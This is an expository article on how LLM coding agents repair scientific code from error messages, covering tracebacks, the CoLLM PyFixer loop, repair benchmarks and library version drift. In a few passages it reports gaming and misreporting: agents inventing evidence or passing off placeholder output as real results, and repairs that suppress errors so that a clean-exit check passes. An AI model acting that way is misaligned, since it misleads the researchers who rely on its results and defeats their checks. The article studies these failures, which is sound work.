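# How LLM coding agents use execution error messages to repair scientific code, and where the loop fails

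## How the repair loop works and what an error message tells the model

A coding agent is a large language model joined to software that can run the programs the model writes. With a language model alone, the user has to find out whether a program works. In the repair loop, the agent runs the program and, if it fails, adds the error message to the model's next input. The model then writes a corrected version, and the cycle repeats.

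Researchers use LLM coding agents to write scientific code, meaning data analysis scripts, simulations and equation solvers. This code depends on outside libraries whose maintainers rename and remove functions, so it often fails with an error message. The message is a good guide to finding a renamed function. The code can also run without an error and produce a wrong number or plot. The agent then has no message to guide a repair, and the mistake is hard to notice because usually nobody knows the correct result in advance.

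### The steps of the loop

1. The model receives a task in plain language and writes a program.
2. The harness runs the program. The harness is the software around the model, such as Claude Code or Codex, that executes code, returns the output and sets the limits.
3. The harness captures what the run returned: the printed output, any error text, and the exit code, a number that is zero if the program ended normally.
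4. The harness adds this material to the model's context, the text that the model receives as input for its next reply. The model has no other view of the run. If the harness trims a long output, the trimmed part does not exist as far as the next revision is concerned.
5. The model writes a revision. Usually this is a change to the program, but some harnesses also let the model issue commands, for instance to install a missing library. One revision followed by one run makes a round.
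6. The harness goes back to step 2, unless the run counts as a success or the budget (the limit on rounds, time or money) has run out.

A repair loop can be very simple. *From LLMs to Agents in Programming* (Kjellberg, Staron and Fotrousi, 2026) describes one built around the C compiler gcc. Its short prompt template contains the faulty program, the compiler's message and a request to fix the code. The agent keeps every attempt and message in a single log and stops after five iterations if the code still doesn't compile. On 699 C programming tasks and 16 models, the loop raised the share of programs that compile by between 5.3 and 79.4 percentage points, depending on the model. The programs' similarity to the reference solutions hardly changed, which fits the loop's design, since it ends as soon as the code compiles and never checks what the program computes.

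In 2023 Xinyun Chen and colleagues introduced Self-Debug, a method in which a model repairs its own program using the execution results and its own explanation of the code. *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2025) divides the feedback used for repair into two kinds. Post-execution feedback consists of the output, the expected output and any error message. If $M$ is the model, $C$ the program, $X$ a test input, $Y$ the expected output and $\tilde{Y}$ the actual one, the revised program is $\tilde{C} = M(C, X, Y, \tilde{Y})$. In-execution feedback is collected during the run. The executor splits the program into blocks, which are stretches of statements with one way in and one way out, and records the variables after each block in a trace $T$. The revised program is then $\tilde{C} = M(C, X, T)$. The model does not receive $Y$ here,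 so it has to judge from the intermediate values alone whether something went wrong. An error message is post-execution feedback, though it also carries one piece of information from inside the run, the place where the program stopped.

### PyFixer, a repair loop for collider physics

CoLLM (Esmail, Hammad and Nojiri, February 2026) is working scientific software that uses the repair loop. Much of the programming in collider physics is selecting interesting particle collisions ("events") from a large file. A CoLLM user describes the selection in plain language, and a language model writes the Python script. CoLLM then runs the script on a sample file. If the script fails, a module called PyFixer tries to repair it.

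PyFixer sends the failing script, with line numbers added, to a second language model, along with the error information and a fixed set of instructions. The instructions tell the model to act as an expert debugger, note the error type and line number, work out what the code is for, look for the root cause and "Fix ALL issues, not just the reported one". They also list the usual remedies for eight types of error, such as missing imports for a NameError. The model must return the complete program, with its original functions intact and no commentary outside the code.

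The model that writes the script always picks the most probable next token, so the same request should give similar code each time. The repair model samples at random from its likely continuations (at a temperature of 0.9), because Esmail and colleagues want it to try different strategies. They also describe the repair as a local edit that leaves working parts of the script alone, but the prompt asks for the whole program back, and a model that regenerates 300 lines with some randomness can alter any of them.

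For a KeyError, which Python raises when a program looks up an entry that a table does not have, the prompt suggests the method `.get()`, which returns an empty value instead of raising an error. This is sometimes right, but if the entry is absent because the script has the wrong name for it, `.get()` removes the only sign of the mistake without fixing it.

PyFixer stops when the script runs or when the number of retries reaches the user's limit. The sample configuration allows three retries, and Esmail and colleagues allowed five in their validation. They report from experience that most execution failures went away within one or two iterations, but they give no tally, so this is better read as a description of the typical case than as a success rate. The usual causes they list are minor ones, namely small syntax errors, missing imports and wrong assumptions about data structures.

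### What a traceback contains

When a Python program stops on an error, Python prints a traceback. Suppose a script reads the masses and speeds of some particles from a file and computes their kinetic energies:

```
Traceback (most recent call last):
  File "/work/energy.py", line 9, in <module>
    value = energy(row["mass"], row["speed"])
            ~~~~~~^^^^^^^^^^^^^^^^^^^^^^^^^^^
  File "/work/energy.py", line 4, in energy
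    return mass * speed**2 / 2
                  ~~~~~^^~
TypeError: unsupported operand type(s) for ** or pow(): 'str' and 'int'
```

The header gives the order of the calls, from the outermost to the most recent. Each entry below it gives a file, a line number and the function containing that line, with `<module>` standing for the top level of the script. Python then repeats the source line and, in recent versions, marks the part it was evaluating. Here line 9 called the function `energy`, and line 4, inside that function, failed while squaring the speed. The last line gives the error type and a short detail. In this case, Python could not raise a piece of text (a `str`) to an integer power.

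The traceback gives the model the exact expression that failed and the exact type mismatch, but not the values or the line with the defect. The program read its numbers from the file as text and never converted them, and the traceback omits the line that read them because that line ran without error. If the model patches line 4 to convert the speed, the next run will raise a new TypeError about the mass, which uses another round. Converting both columns where the script reads them fixes both errors at once, but to find that repair the model needs the source code as well as the message.

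Python's official tutorial, *Errors and Exceptions*, gives a similar warning that the arrows in a syntax error mark where Python detected the problem, and the mistake may be just before that point. The tutorial also explains that if a second error occurs while the program is handling a first, Python prints both, with the second at the bottom. A harness that keeps only the last few lines of output will then omit the first error, which is the cause.

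The error type is the most compact clue in the traceback. Python's *Built-in Exceptions* defines the types in the table below except the timeout, which usually comes from the harness when it stops a program that has run too long.

| Failure | In the message | Missing from the message |
|---|---|---|
| ModuleNotFoundError | The import name that Python could not locate | The name under which to install it |
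| ImportError | The module, and the name Python could not find in it | Whether the name moved, changed or never existed |
| AttributeError | The object, often a library, and the attribute it lacks | The replacement, and the version of the library |
| TypeError | The operation or function, and the mismatch in types or arguments | Where the unsuitable object came from; often, which arguments the function accepts |
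| NameError | The undefined name | Whether the cause is a typo, a missing import or a skipped step |
| ValueError | A complaint about a value of the right type, in the library author's words | The step that produced the value, and often the value itself |
| KeyError | The missing key and usually nothing else | The keys that do exist |
| Timeout | The time limit, perhaps with some partial output | Whether the program was slow, stuck or nearly done |

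Error messages vary in how much they tell the model. Recent versions of Python sometimes suggest a similarly spelled name, and a library's author can write the whole fix into the message. Authors can also raise the wrong type of error.

An error's type describes a symptom, and one cause can produce several types. The release notes for version 2.4.0 of NumPy, the standard Python library for numerical arrays, list several removals. A script that calls the removed function `numpy.trapz` stops with an AttributeError, but if it imports that function by name at the top of the file, it stops with an ImportError. A script that still passes the removed `interpolation` argument to `numpy.percentile` gets a TypeError. In all three cases the script was written for an older version of NumPy, but the error type alone doesn't show this.

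### One script, three runs

A small invented script can show how the usefulness of the message falls off. It is meant to add up the brightness along a line across a microscope image. Before it touches any image, it tests its integration function on a curve whose area is known, x squared between 0 and 1:

```python
import numpy as np
from skimage.measure import profile_line

def area(y, x):
    return np.trapz(y, x)

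x = np.linspace(0, 1, 11)
print(area(x**2, x))
```

The machine has NumPy 2.4.0 and no image library.

**Run one** stops at line 2 with a ModuleNotFoundError for `skimage`. According to the library's instructions, users import `skimage` but install scikit-image, so the obvious fix of installing a package named `skimage` is wrong. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Distribution package vs. import package* explains that nothing forces the two names to match, and that installing whatever name appears in an import line can bring in an unintended or even malicious package. Here the wrong guess is harmless. Ecosyste.ms' *Projects*, a catalogue of open-source software, lists `skimage` on Python's public package index as a dummy that points to scikit-image. The catalogue shows one release, more than nine years old, and 36,229 downloads in a month, so evidently many people and programs make this guess.

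The message therefore lacks the information needed to repair run one, and the model has to get it from its training or a search. The model also needs a harness that lets it install software. PyFixer's prompt mentions installing missing packages but asks for a reply in Python code, so a model given that prompt may well rewrite the script to avoid the library.

**Run two**, with scikit-image installed, stops at line 5 with an AttributeError because the `numpy` module has no `trapz`. NumPy's maintainers deprecated the function (marked it for removal) in version 2.0 and removed it in 2.4.0. The replacement is `numpy.trapezoid`. Such removals are routine, and version 2.5.0, released in June, removed many more of the features deprecated in the 2.0 series (NumPy, 2026).

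The bare `AttributeError` contains only the old name. Python's earlier message was more helpful: between the deprecation and the removal, each use of `trapz` triggered a warning that recommended `trapezoid`. *numpy.trapz is deprecated*, an entry in the issue tracker of the gravitational-wave observatory LIGO, reproduces the warning from a program that computes signal-to-noise ratios and asks for the recommended update. Because a warning does not stop a program, a loop that calls the model only after a failure never passes the warning along, and the eventual error may not include the advice.

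**Run three** comes after the model revises line 5. It uses the right new name but writes `np.trapezoid(y)`, leaving out `x`, the positions of the points. The error message didn't mention the arguments, so it couldn't help the model avoid this mistake. The script prints 3.35 and exits normally.

The correct output is 0.335. The trapezoidal rule joins neighbouring points with straight lines and adds up the areas of the strips beneath. For equally spaced points, the total is the spacing times the sum of the heights, with the first and last heights halved. The eleven heights are 0, 0.01, 0.04 and so on up to 1. They sum to 3.85, or 3.35 with the two end values halved. Multiplying by the spacing of 0.1 gives 0.335. But if a call to `trapezoid` includes neither positions nor a spacing, NumPy uses a spacing of 1. This default is documented and sensible, but here it makes the answer ten times too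 large.

### Running and being right

Runs one and two ended in execution errors, which stop the program and produce a message. Run three was a silent failure, in which the program ran to the end and gave a wrong result without a message. A loop with PyFixer's stopping rule ends there and counts the script as repaired.

Catching the error requires information about the answer that Python doesn't have. The most direct source is a reference result, a trusted answer to compare with the output within a stated tolerance. The tolerance has to be chosen carefully even in this toy case. The exact area is one third, and the correct script returns 0.335, which is off by half a percent because the script uses only eleven points. A tolerance of 1% accepts 0.335 and rejects 3.35, but a tolerance of 0.1% rejects both and makes the model try to repair a correct script. With 50 points, the example in NumPy's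 documentation gives 0.3334 and passes either test.

An easier check needs no reference result, because the curve never rises above 1 and the interval is 1 wide, which means the area cannot exceed 1. In-execution feedback would help only a model that applies this check, since the trace would show eleven correct heights followed by a result of 3.35, and neither looks strange on its own.

An ambiguous request can produce scripts that run without errors but give different results. Esmail and colleagues gave CoLLM the same request and the same file of 30,000 simulated events several times. Of the ten scripts that applied the selection criteria one after another, nine kept 1,381 events and one kept 1,334. The request was for the mass of "the two leading jets", a jet being a spray of particles that the detector treats as one object. The script that kept 1,334 events chose the two leading jets from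 those that had passed the earlier cuts, while the other nine chose from all jets in the event. Every script ran, so the repair loop had nothing to act on. Esmail and colleagues accept both readings as correct and attribute the difference to the request's ambiguity. They found the difference by comparing the printed counts, and recommend having another language model compare pairs of scripts to find such discrepancies.

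CoLLM also guards against silent failures by giving the model that writes the script explicit formulas and file conventions. These instructions include a reminder to add particle momenta, because a script that subtracts them still runs.

A repair can even hide an error instead of fixing it. Python lets a program catch an error and continue, so a revision that wraps the failing line in a handler will satisfy any loop that only checks for a clean exit. The Python tutorial advises programmers to catch only the specific errors they intend to handle and to let unexpected ones through, but a loop that rewards clean exits encourages the opposite.

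### Two measures of repair

Success@t is the share of attempts that have produced a correct program by round t, so success@0 is the share that were correct before any repair. The first-attempt fix rate is the share of failures fixed by the first revision after the error. The two can look very different on the same data. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, and gave it feedback from tests with trusted answers. With the more detailed of two kinds of feedback, success@0 was 92.1% (151 problems), success@1 was 93.9% (154) and success@2 was 95.1% (156). Only 13 programs failed at the start, and the first revision fixed 3 of them, a first-attempt fix rate of 23% (assuming that no correct program broke along the way).

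Both measures depend on what counts as correct or repaired. In the microscope script, the first revision after each error removed that error, so two out of two were repaired if "repaired" means that the message disappeared. At round 2, the script succeeds if a clean exit counts as correct, but fails if its output must match the reference result. A larger budget would not change that failure, because the loop has already stopped.

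## Repeated repair on short programming problems

Most controlled experiments on the repair loop use general programming tasks, not scientific code. They are a useful baseline for scientific code because the problems are short and come with tests, so the harness can check after every run whether the program is correct. A researcher's harness usually can't do this.

### Four rounds of repair

*How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) reports round-by-round success rates for seven models released in 2024 and 2025. Each model wrote a first attempt and then had up to four repair rounds. The problems came from HumanEval and the cleaned-up version of MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), which has 257 short Python tasks. After a failed run, the harness sent the model the problem, its latest program and the error message, and simply asked for a correction. The same tests produced the error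 messages and decided whether the program was correct.

| Model | HumanEval success@0 | @1 | @2 | @3 | @4 | MBPP success@0 | MBPP success@4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.1% | 73.2% | 75.6% | 76.2% | 76.8% | 55.6% | 71.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.9% | 89.6% | 90.9% | 92.7% | 93.3% | 67.7% | 90.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 75.6% | 84.8% | 87.2% | 89.0% | 89.6% | 65.4% | 83.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 87.2% | 91.5% | 92.7% | 93.9% | 93.9% | 72.0% | 92.6% |
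| Qwen3 32B | 87.8% | 90.2% | 92.1% | 92.7% | 92.7% | 70.8% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.6% | 95.7% | 95.7% | 96.3% | 96.3% | 63.8% | 93.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.2% | 82.9% | 86.6% | 89.6% | 90.2% | 66.5% | 92.2% |

Every model improved on both benchmarks, and the first two rounds produced between 76% and 95% of the improvement. Gains shrink in later rounds partly because few failures are left and partly because those failures are harder to fix. Arimbur's counts for the seven models add up to 229 failed first attempts on HumanEval. The first revision fixed 78 of them (34%). The second fixed 21 of the 151 programs still failing (14%), the third 16 of 130 (12%) and the fourth 4 of 114 (4%). The remaining 110 never passed. The models also differed a lot at the first revision, when Gemini 2.5 Flash fixed 15 of its 22 failures and Llama 3.1 8B fixed 10 of 54.

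A large gain from repair can simply mean a poor first attempt. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained the most on HumanEval (17.1 percentage points), but its replies mixed reasoning with code and the harness sometimes failed to separate them, so some of its repairs probably just corrected formatting. The effect is clearer in Qwen3, which started at 75.0% with its reasoning mode on and gained 14.0 points to reach 89.0%. With the mode off, it gained only 4.9 points but reached 92.7%.

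Some of the benefit could also come from having five tries, whatever the error messages contain. To check this, Arimbur had four of the models write five independent programs per problem at a temperature of 0.8, and counted a problem as solved if any of the five passed. Repair solved more problems for Llama 3.3 70B (93.3% against 90.9%) and Scout (89.6% against 86.0%), tied for Qwen3, and solved fewer for the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B (76.8% against 79.9%). It used fewer tokens for all four models. These gaps amount to a handful of problems, and the repair runs used a temperature of 0, so it is hard to say how much the error messages contributed.

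The wording of the repair request also mattered. When Arimbur told the models to work out what the error meant, then its root cause, then the fix, Llama 3.3 70B gained 12.2 points in two rounds, compared with 6.7 with the bare request. The true difference may be smaller, because the model's starting rate varied by three points between runs that should have been identical. On 50 harder problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive programming tasks, repair helped all four models tested, but the best model solved 16% of the problems after repair.

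### Error types, and two programs

On HumanEval, models eventually repaired about 77% of name errors, 66% of syntax errors and 45% of failed assertions. An assertion is a line in the test that raises an AssertionError if the program's answer differs from the expected one. A program that fails an assertion has run to the end and returned the wrong value, so without the test it would have failed silently.

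The difference in repair rates fits what the messages contain. A NameError includes the undefined name, while a bare AssertionError shows that the answer was wrong but not what the program computed. Failed assertions were the most common first error for every model, so the rates for name and syntax errors are based on far fewer cases. On MBPP, where the problems are shorter, the models repaired about 63% of failed assertions.

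Scout needed three revisions to solve HumanEval problem 77, which asks whether an integer is a perfect cube. Its first program stopped with a TypeError, the first revision ran but failed a test, the second raised a TypeError again, and the third passed. Negative input probably caused the TypeErrors, because Python returns a complex number for a fractional power of a negative number and cannot round complex numbers. Arimbur interprets the changing errors as a sign that the model was restructuring its approach rather than making superficial edits.

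Maverick's attempts at problem 32 look similar at first, but none passed. The task is to write a very small numerical solver that finds a zero of a polynomial from its coefficients. The test passes if the polynomial's value at the returned point is within 0.0001 of zero. Maverick's five programs produced a failed assertion, a NameError, two more failed assertions and finally a timeout. The AssertionError didn't include the polynomial's value, so the model had no information about how far that value was from zero.

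The design of the loop probably made this worse. Each repair prompt held only the latest program and error, so by the fourth revision the model had no record of the first three and could retry an idea that had already failed.

Arimbur calls this thrashing and credits the earlier account to *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson et al., 2024), first posted in 2023. Using models of that time, Olausson and colleagues found that the gains from repair were often modest once they counted the extra computation, and that weaker models could introduce new errors while repairing old ones. They suspected that the main limit was the model's ability to explain what was wrong with its own code. Gains grew substantially when a stronger model supplied the explanation, and explanations from human participants helped even GPT-4, then the strongest model, much more than its own did.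 Arimbur's results update the finding about weaker models, since even the 8-billion-parameter Llama now gains from a plain prompt. However, 110 programs never passed, which suggests that repair is still limited, though no longer at the same point.

### Longer runs

Current agents often run for much longer than four rounds. *CodeTracer* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) varied the limit from 5 to 300 iterations for five models in several harnesses. The tasks, which were fixing bugs in whole repositories and completing jobs at a command line, were larger than HumanEval's. Each executed command counts as an iteration, even if it only reads a file, so 40 iterations include far fewer than 40 rounds of repair.

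| Limit (iterations) | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3-Coder-480B | Kimi-K2-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.7% | 38.7% | 12.4% | 9.8% | 10.6% |
| 20 | 30.1% | 45.5% | 27.5% | 18.2% | 23.0% |
| 40 | 38.0% | 47.1% | 38.2% | 28.9% | 29.1% |
| 100 | 41.7% | 47.1% | 39.8% | 31.7% | 32.6% |
| 150 or more | 41.7% | 47.1% | 39.8% | 32.1% | 33.3% |

The share of solved tasks rose quickly up to about 40 iterations and then barely moved, while token use kept rising. When the limit was raised from 40 iterations to 150 or more, Claude Sonnet 4 used 80% more tokens and solved 3.7 percentage points more tasks, while GPT-5 solved no more. These are 2025 models, and newer ones finish much longer tasks, so the 40-iteration figure should not be assumed to apply to them.

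Li and colleagues attribute the plateau to early commitment to a wrong hypothesis. For example, an agent decides that the bug is in one file and spends its remaining iterations on trial-and-error edits there. They base this on runs they annotated by hand, tracing back from the failing test to the earliest decision that led to it. Two people separately annotated a sample of runs and agreed reasonably well on which step that was (Cohen's kappa of 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement). In solved runs, 22% of steps were ineffective, compared with 40% in unsolved runs. The agents' exploration was almost as useful in unsolved runs as in solved ones, so they were still finding relevant information but not turning it into correct changes.

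A plateau could also mean that the remaining tasks were too hard for the model. The best evidence against this is a replay experiment in which Li and colleagues gave the same model a diagnosis of its failed run and let it start again with the same budget. Every model then solved some of the tasks it had failed. Part of that recovery may be due to the second try alone, since an agent sometimes solves a task on another attempt after failing it once.

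Environment and dependency errors, such as a missing package, came early in the work. Edits in the wrong place, wrong hypotheses and misread test results dominated later, when the agent was changing code and checking the changes. An agent can therefore fix many errors with informative messages during setup and still fail later, when the messages carry little information.

On tasks that none of the five models could solve, the agents behaved similarly, often inventing evidence, presenting placeholder output as a real result, or stopping early. The unsolved task categories included advanced scientific computing.

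### Revisions that do harm

A failed revision uses up a round, but it can also damage code that worked, for example by changing too much. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) measures this by planting bugs in working programs, so the necessary edit is known in advance. Its main set has 5,751 programs, each with one to four single-line bugs, and the models were prompted to make minimal edits.

The benchmark reports two measures besides the usual test pass rate. Recall is the share of the planted bugs that the model fixed. Precision is, roughly, the share of the model's edited lines that were needed:

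$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|\hat{E}|}\sum_{i=1}^{k} F(\hat{C}_i)\,|E_i|$$

Here $\hat{E}$ is the set of lines the model edited, $k$ the number of bugs and $|E_i|$ the number of lines that bug $i$ requires. $\hat{C}_i$ is the program with the model's edit for bug $i$ and the known fixes for all the others, and $F$ is 1 if that program passes the tests and 0 if it fails. A model that rewrites twenty lines to fix two one-line bugs has a recall of 100% and a precision of 10%. (The published scores are slightly more lenient, allowing a couple of extra lines per bug.)

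GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests on almost the same share of programs, 76.1% and 75.7% respectively, but GPT-5.1-Codex had a precision of 39.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 71.8%. On a second set with multi-line bugs, some of them in whole repositories, the newer GPT-5.5 passed 84.3% with a precision of 60.9%, while Claude Opus 4.7 passed 75.8% with a precision of 77.8%.

On 500 of the programs, models allowed up to three further revisions passed more tests and fixed more bugs, but the precision of their edits stayed flat or fell, even when they could see the tests and the error messages. Claude Code had the highest precision among the agents, at about 50%.

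A rewrite that passes a thorough test suite is harder to review but not wrong. The danger is that a rewrite breaks code that no test covers. In a sample of failed repairs that contained some correct edits, 39% had fixed every planted bug but broken something else. PyFixer's whole-program rewrites run the same risk, and it has no tests to catch the damage.

Repeated revision can also damage working code. In *Looping Is Not Reliability*, Gao, Yang and Yang (2026) had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, revise each of 30 faulty HumanEval programs three times, even if an earlier revision had already fixed the program. They compared six conditions, which differed in the evidence the model received before each revision, and ran each with five random seeds, for a total of 900 repair trajectories.

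In the 150 trajectories where the model always saw a trace of the current program, 82.0% of the programs were correct after one revision, 67.3% after two, and 69.3% after three. Over the same revisions, the share that had been correct at some point rose from 82.0% to 85.3%. Success@t measures the share that had been correct at some point, so it would show steady improvement.

Gao and colleagues describe the balance with a simple equation. Let $q_t$ be the share of programs that are correct after revision $t$, $\alpha$ the chance that a revision fixes a wrong program, and $\beta$ the chance that it breaks a correct one. Then

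$$q_{t+1} - q_t = (1-q_t)\,\alpha - q_t\,\beta$$

and another revision does more harm than good once $q_t$ exceeds $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. Their percentages imply that the second revision fixed 4 of 27 wrong programs and broke 26 of 123 correct ones, so $\alpha$ was about 0.15 and $\beta$ about 0.21. At those rates a further revision pays only while fewer than about 41% of the programs are correct, and 82% already were.

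An ordinary loop stops when the tests pass and would have avoided these losses, so the result matters for loops that have no test to stop them. It may also exaggerate how often a model breaks good code. In a separate experiment, the model could return the program unchanged. Given an up-to-date trace, it lost only 5 of 135 correct programs, each time because it declared the work done and returned no code.

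That separate experiment mainly tested stale traces, which are error reports that describe an earlier version of the program. Gao and colleagues gave models a correct program and the failure trace from the wrong version that preceded it. Qwen2.5-14B broke 34 of 135 correct programs when given a stale trace and 4 of 135 when given a current one, a difference of 22 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9 to 37). It broke 17 when given neutral filler text of the same length, so some of the harm came from being prompted to revise at all. The difference between the stale trace and the filler was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

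Problem 89 shows the mechanism. The program encrypts text by shifting each letter four places along the alphabet. Given the trace from an earlier, wrong version that shifted by 12, the 7-billion-parameter model changed the correct 4 back to 12 with all five random seeds. The inputs and expected outputs in the trace were accurate, but they appeared in it as a description of the current code. The larger model didn't make this mistake, though it made others like it.

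As a remedy, Gao and colleagues propose labeling each trace with a fingerprint of the code that produced it, rejecting any trace that does not match the current program, and keeping the last version that passed. With these guards combined, the 7-billion-parameter model broke none of 135 correct programs, compared with 13 without them, but it also repaired fewer of the wrong ones, 93 instead of 100. Tests on 24 bugs in real repositories were inconclusive because the agents completed almost no tasks with or without the guards.

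### Looking inside the run

A failed assertion may be hard to repair because its message leaves out what the program computed. *TraceCoder* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses print statements to show the model more of the run. The same language model plays three roles. The first inserts print statements into the failing program without changing its logic, the second reads the resulting log and plans a repair, and the third carries out the plan. The harness also keeps a record of failed attempts, which Arimbur's loop lacked, and returns to the best earlier version when a revision passes fewer tests.

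The example is a function that should return the strictly positive numbers in a list. It keeps every number greater than or equal to zero, so for the list 0, 1, −1 it returns 0 and 1. The log shows the program checking 0, finding the condition true and adding 0 to the output, which points to the faulty comparison. A good model would probably find this bug from the failed test alone. The same kind of log is more useful in a long calculation, where the wrong value appears many steps before the output.

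With Gemini 2.5 Flash and at most five repair attempts, TraceCoder solved 82% of the tasks in ClassEval, which asks for whole Python classes, against 61% for the best competing method. On HumanEval it only tied with the best competitor at 99.4%, because there was almost nothing left to gain. To see which parts mattered, Huang and colleagues removed them one at a time on BigCodeBench, a set of more realistic tasks:

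| Version of TraceCoder | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Complete | 89.0% |
| Without the record of failed attempts | 86.8% |
| Without the return to the best version | 84.6% |
| Without the print statements | 78.5% |
| No repair at all | 53.8% |

The print statements added 10.5 points, more than the two safeguards against cycling and regression did. Wrong answers remained the largest group of failures, at 6.3% of tasks, followed by runtime errors at 4.2%.

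On larger programs, printing everything would fill the model's context. Human programmers usually work with an interactive debugger such as Python's pdb, which pauses a program and steps through it line by line. Xiang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Autonomous Debugging Agents with Efficient Dynamic Analysis*, found that such debuggers suit language models badly, because each small step takes a full call to the model and returns one fragment of information. Their Agent-centric Debugging Interface works with whole function calls instead. For a chosen call, the model receives the arguments, the return value, and each line that ran, along with the variables that line changed. The model can set a breakpoint on a function, move between calls, or request a map of which function called which.

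The new interface was tested with Claude Sonnet 3.7 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from Python projects. A basic agent that saw only the final output of each run solved 55.0% of the tasks at an average cost of $1.02 per task. With pdb, it solved 55.8% at $1.62, and with the new interface, 63.8% at $1.28. Adding the interface to two existing agents increased the number of tasks solved by 6.2% to 18.5%, for example from 264 to 292. Weaker models used the interface less often. Qwen3 called it in 28% of tasks, compared with 71% for Claude.

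In one task from the astronomy library Astropy, a function that reports which inputs of a model affect which outputs returned a wrong matrix for nested models without raising an error. The basic agent patched the code blindly, saw the same matrix again and kept guessing. The agent with pdb had 29 debugger interactions without clear progress. The function-level view shows the fault in a single call, where a helper function fills part of a matrix with ones instead of copying the values it received.

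Someone had already reported that the Astropy matrix was wrong and described the correct one. TraceCoder starts only after a test fails. Neither tool would start on a script that exits normally and has no test or user complaint.

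## Code written for an older version of a library

Scientific Python programs depend on libraries that change often. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tracked the public functions of NumPy, SciPy and PyTorch through nine or ten versions of each library. Depending on the library, between 33% and 71% of the functions were added, removed or had their arguments changed. In about 70,000 dependency lists from public GitHub projects, the versions in use spanned almost the whole release history of each library.

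A language model's training data contains correct calls for many versions of the same function, usually without a version label, and training compresses them into a single set of weights. The machine that runs the model's program has only one version of the library installed. If the model writes a call that belongs to another version, the program may stop with an error, or the call may run and behave differently.

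In 2024, Chong Wang and colleagues tested the models of the time on 145 mappings from a deprecated function to its replacement, drawn from eight Python libraries. The models used the deprecated function in 25% to 38% of cases.

### Why the traceback omits the replacement

When code calls a removed function, the AttributeError contains the old name but not its replacement. Python searches only the library's current contents, so it cannot distinguish a removed function from a misspelled or invented one. The replacement is listed in the release notes, outside the running program. Maintainers can add code that intercepts the lookup and raises an error with the replacement, as NumPy's did for `np.float_` and some other names in version 2.0, but they have to write a message for each removed name.

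Sometimes replacing a single name would not fix the code. *GitChameleon 2.0*, a benchmark of version-specific problems, includes one on version 3.0.0 of Flask, a web library whose maintainers had redesigned how programs customize JSON output. Claude 3.7 Sonnet used the outdated `app.json.encoder`, which caused an AttributeError, according to Misra, Islah and colleagues (2026). Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the problem by defining a new class based on Flask's `DefaultJSONProvider` and assigning it to `app.json`. Suggesting a similarly spelled attribute would not lead a model to this solution.

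Even an incomplete error message is valuable, because the model often has no other sign that its knowledge is out of date. Cipollone and colleagues tested the version-specific knowledge of 13 models, the newest of them GPT-5.5, without giving them tools. In one task, the models filled in a missing library call in real code. A description of the function, with its name removed, raised accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points. Adding the version number changed some answers but gave no further gain, which suggests that the models' weights hold little knowledge organized by version.

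GPT-5.5 scored 92.3 out of 100 on functions that had stayed the same and 86.1 on those that had changed, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 89.3 and 82.4. The gap was widest for the most recent library versions. Extended reasoning, tested on PyTorch with three of the models, raised the scores but did not close the gap.

The models rarely chose a function that existed only in another version. More often they chose a different function that existed in the installed version, typically a common one that had worked in most versions. Such a call runs without an error even if the result is wrong, so the agent has no reason to open the documentation. But when the models had to write out a function's full signature (its list of arguments and their defaults), 6% to 14% of the arguments generally belonged to another version.

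### When the documentation contradicts the model's memory

An obvious remedy is to put the current documentation in the model's context. Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, tested how well this works on 270 real updates to eight Python libraries, including NumPy, SciPy, pandas and PyTorch. All the updates came from versions released after December 2023, later than the training data of the 11 models in the test. They fall into three kinds:

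- Deprecation: the maintainers removed a function or marked it for removal, and recommended an alternative. For example, SciPy dropped `scipy.histogram` in favor of `numpy.histogram`.
- Modification: the function remains, but its name, parameters or return type changed.
- Addition: the function is new, such as `numpy.unique_values` in NumPy 2.0.

For each update, a model had to write a short program that used the updated function correctly. In one condition, its prompt contained only a brief description of the update. In another, it also contained the full documentation, with the signature, parameters and usage notes. GPT-5 mini then judged whether the program attempted to use the updated function at all, and it agreed with human judgments on 91.4% of a sample of 1,000. Ashik and colleagues ran the programs that passed this filter, each in an environment with the right library version.

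The table gives the share of those programs that ran, averaged over the 11 models.

| Kind of update | Updates | Description only | With documentation | With documentation, reasoning and self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deprecation | 45 | 45.7% | 77.2% | 78.9% |
| Modification | 128 | 44.4% | 58.2% | 67.9% |
| Addition | 97 | 37.5% | 63.7% | 74.8% |
| Average of the three | | 42.55% | 66.36% | 73.9% |

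These rates exclude programs that ignored the update, which were about a quarter of the total with only a description and 7% with documentation. Across all attempts, the share of programs that both used the update and ran was roughly 34% with only a description, 58% with documentation, and 67% with documentation, reasoning, and self-reflection.

For self-reflection, the prompt told the model to check its program before answering. The model had to confirm that its program avoided the removed function, gave the alternative all its required arguments, invented no arguments and was valid Python, and to rewrite the program if any check failed. Together with an instruction to reason step by step, this raised the average from 66% to 74%, a relative gain of about 11%. Most of the gain came from self-reflection. The checks did not run the code, so the models never saw an error message.

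Ashik and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to a conflict between parametric and contextual knowledge. Parametric knowledge is what training stored in the model's weights, which may include thousands of examples of the old usage. Contextual knowledge is what the prompt contains, here one page about the new usage. If they disagree, the model may follow the page, fall back on the old pattern or mix the two.

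Even with documentation and self-reflection, 195 programs failed to adopt the update. Of these, 42.1% left out what the update required, 16.4% used only the old function and 12.3% mixed old and new. When prompted to use `numpy.unique_values`, GPT-4o mini called the older `numpy.unique` and stored the result in a variable named `unique_values`.

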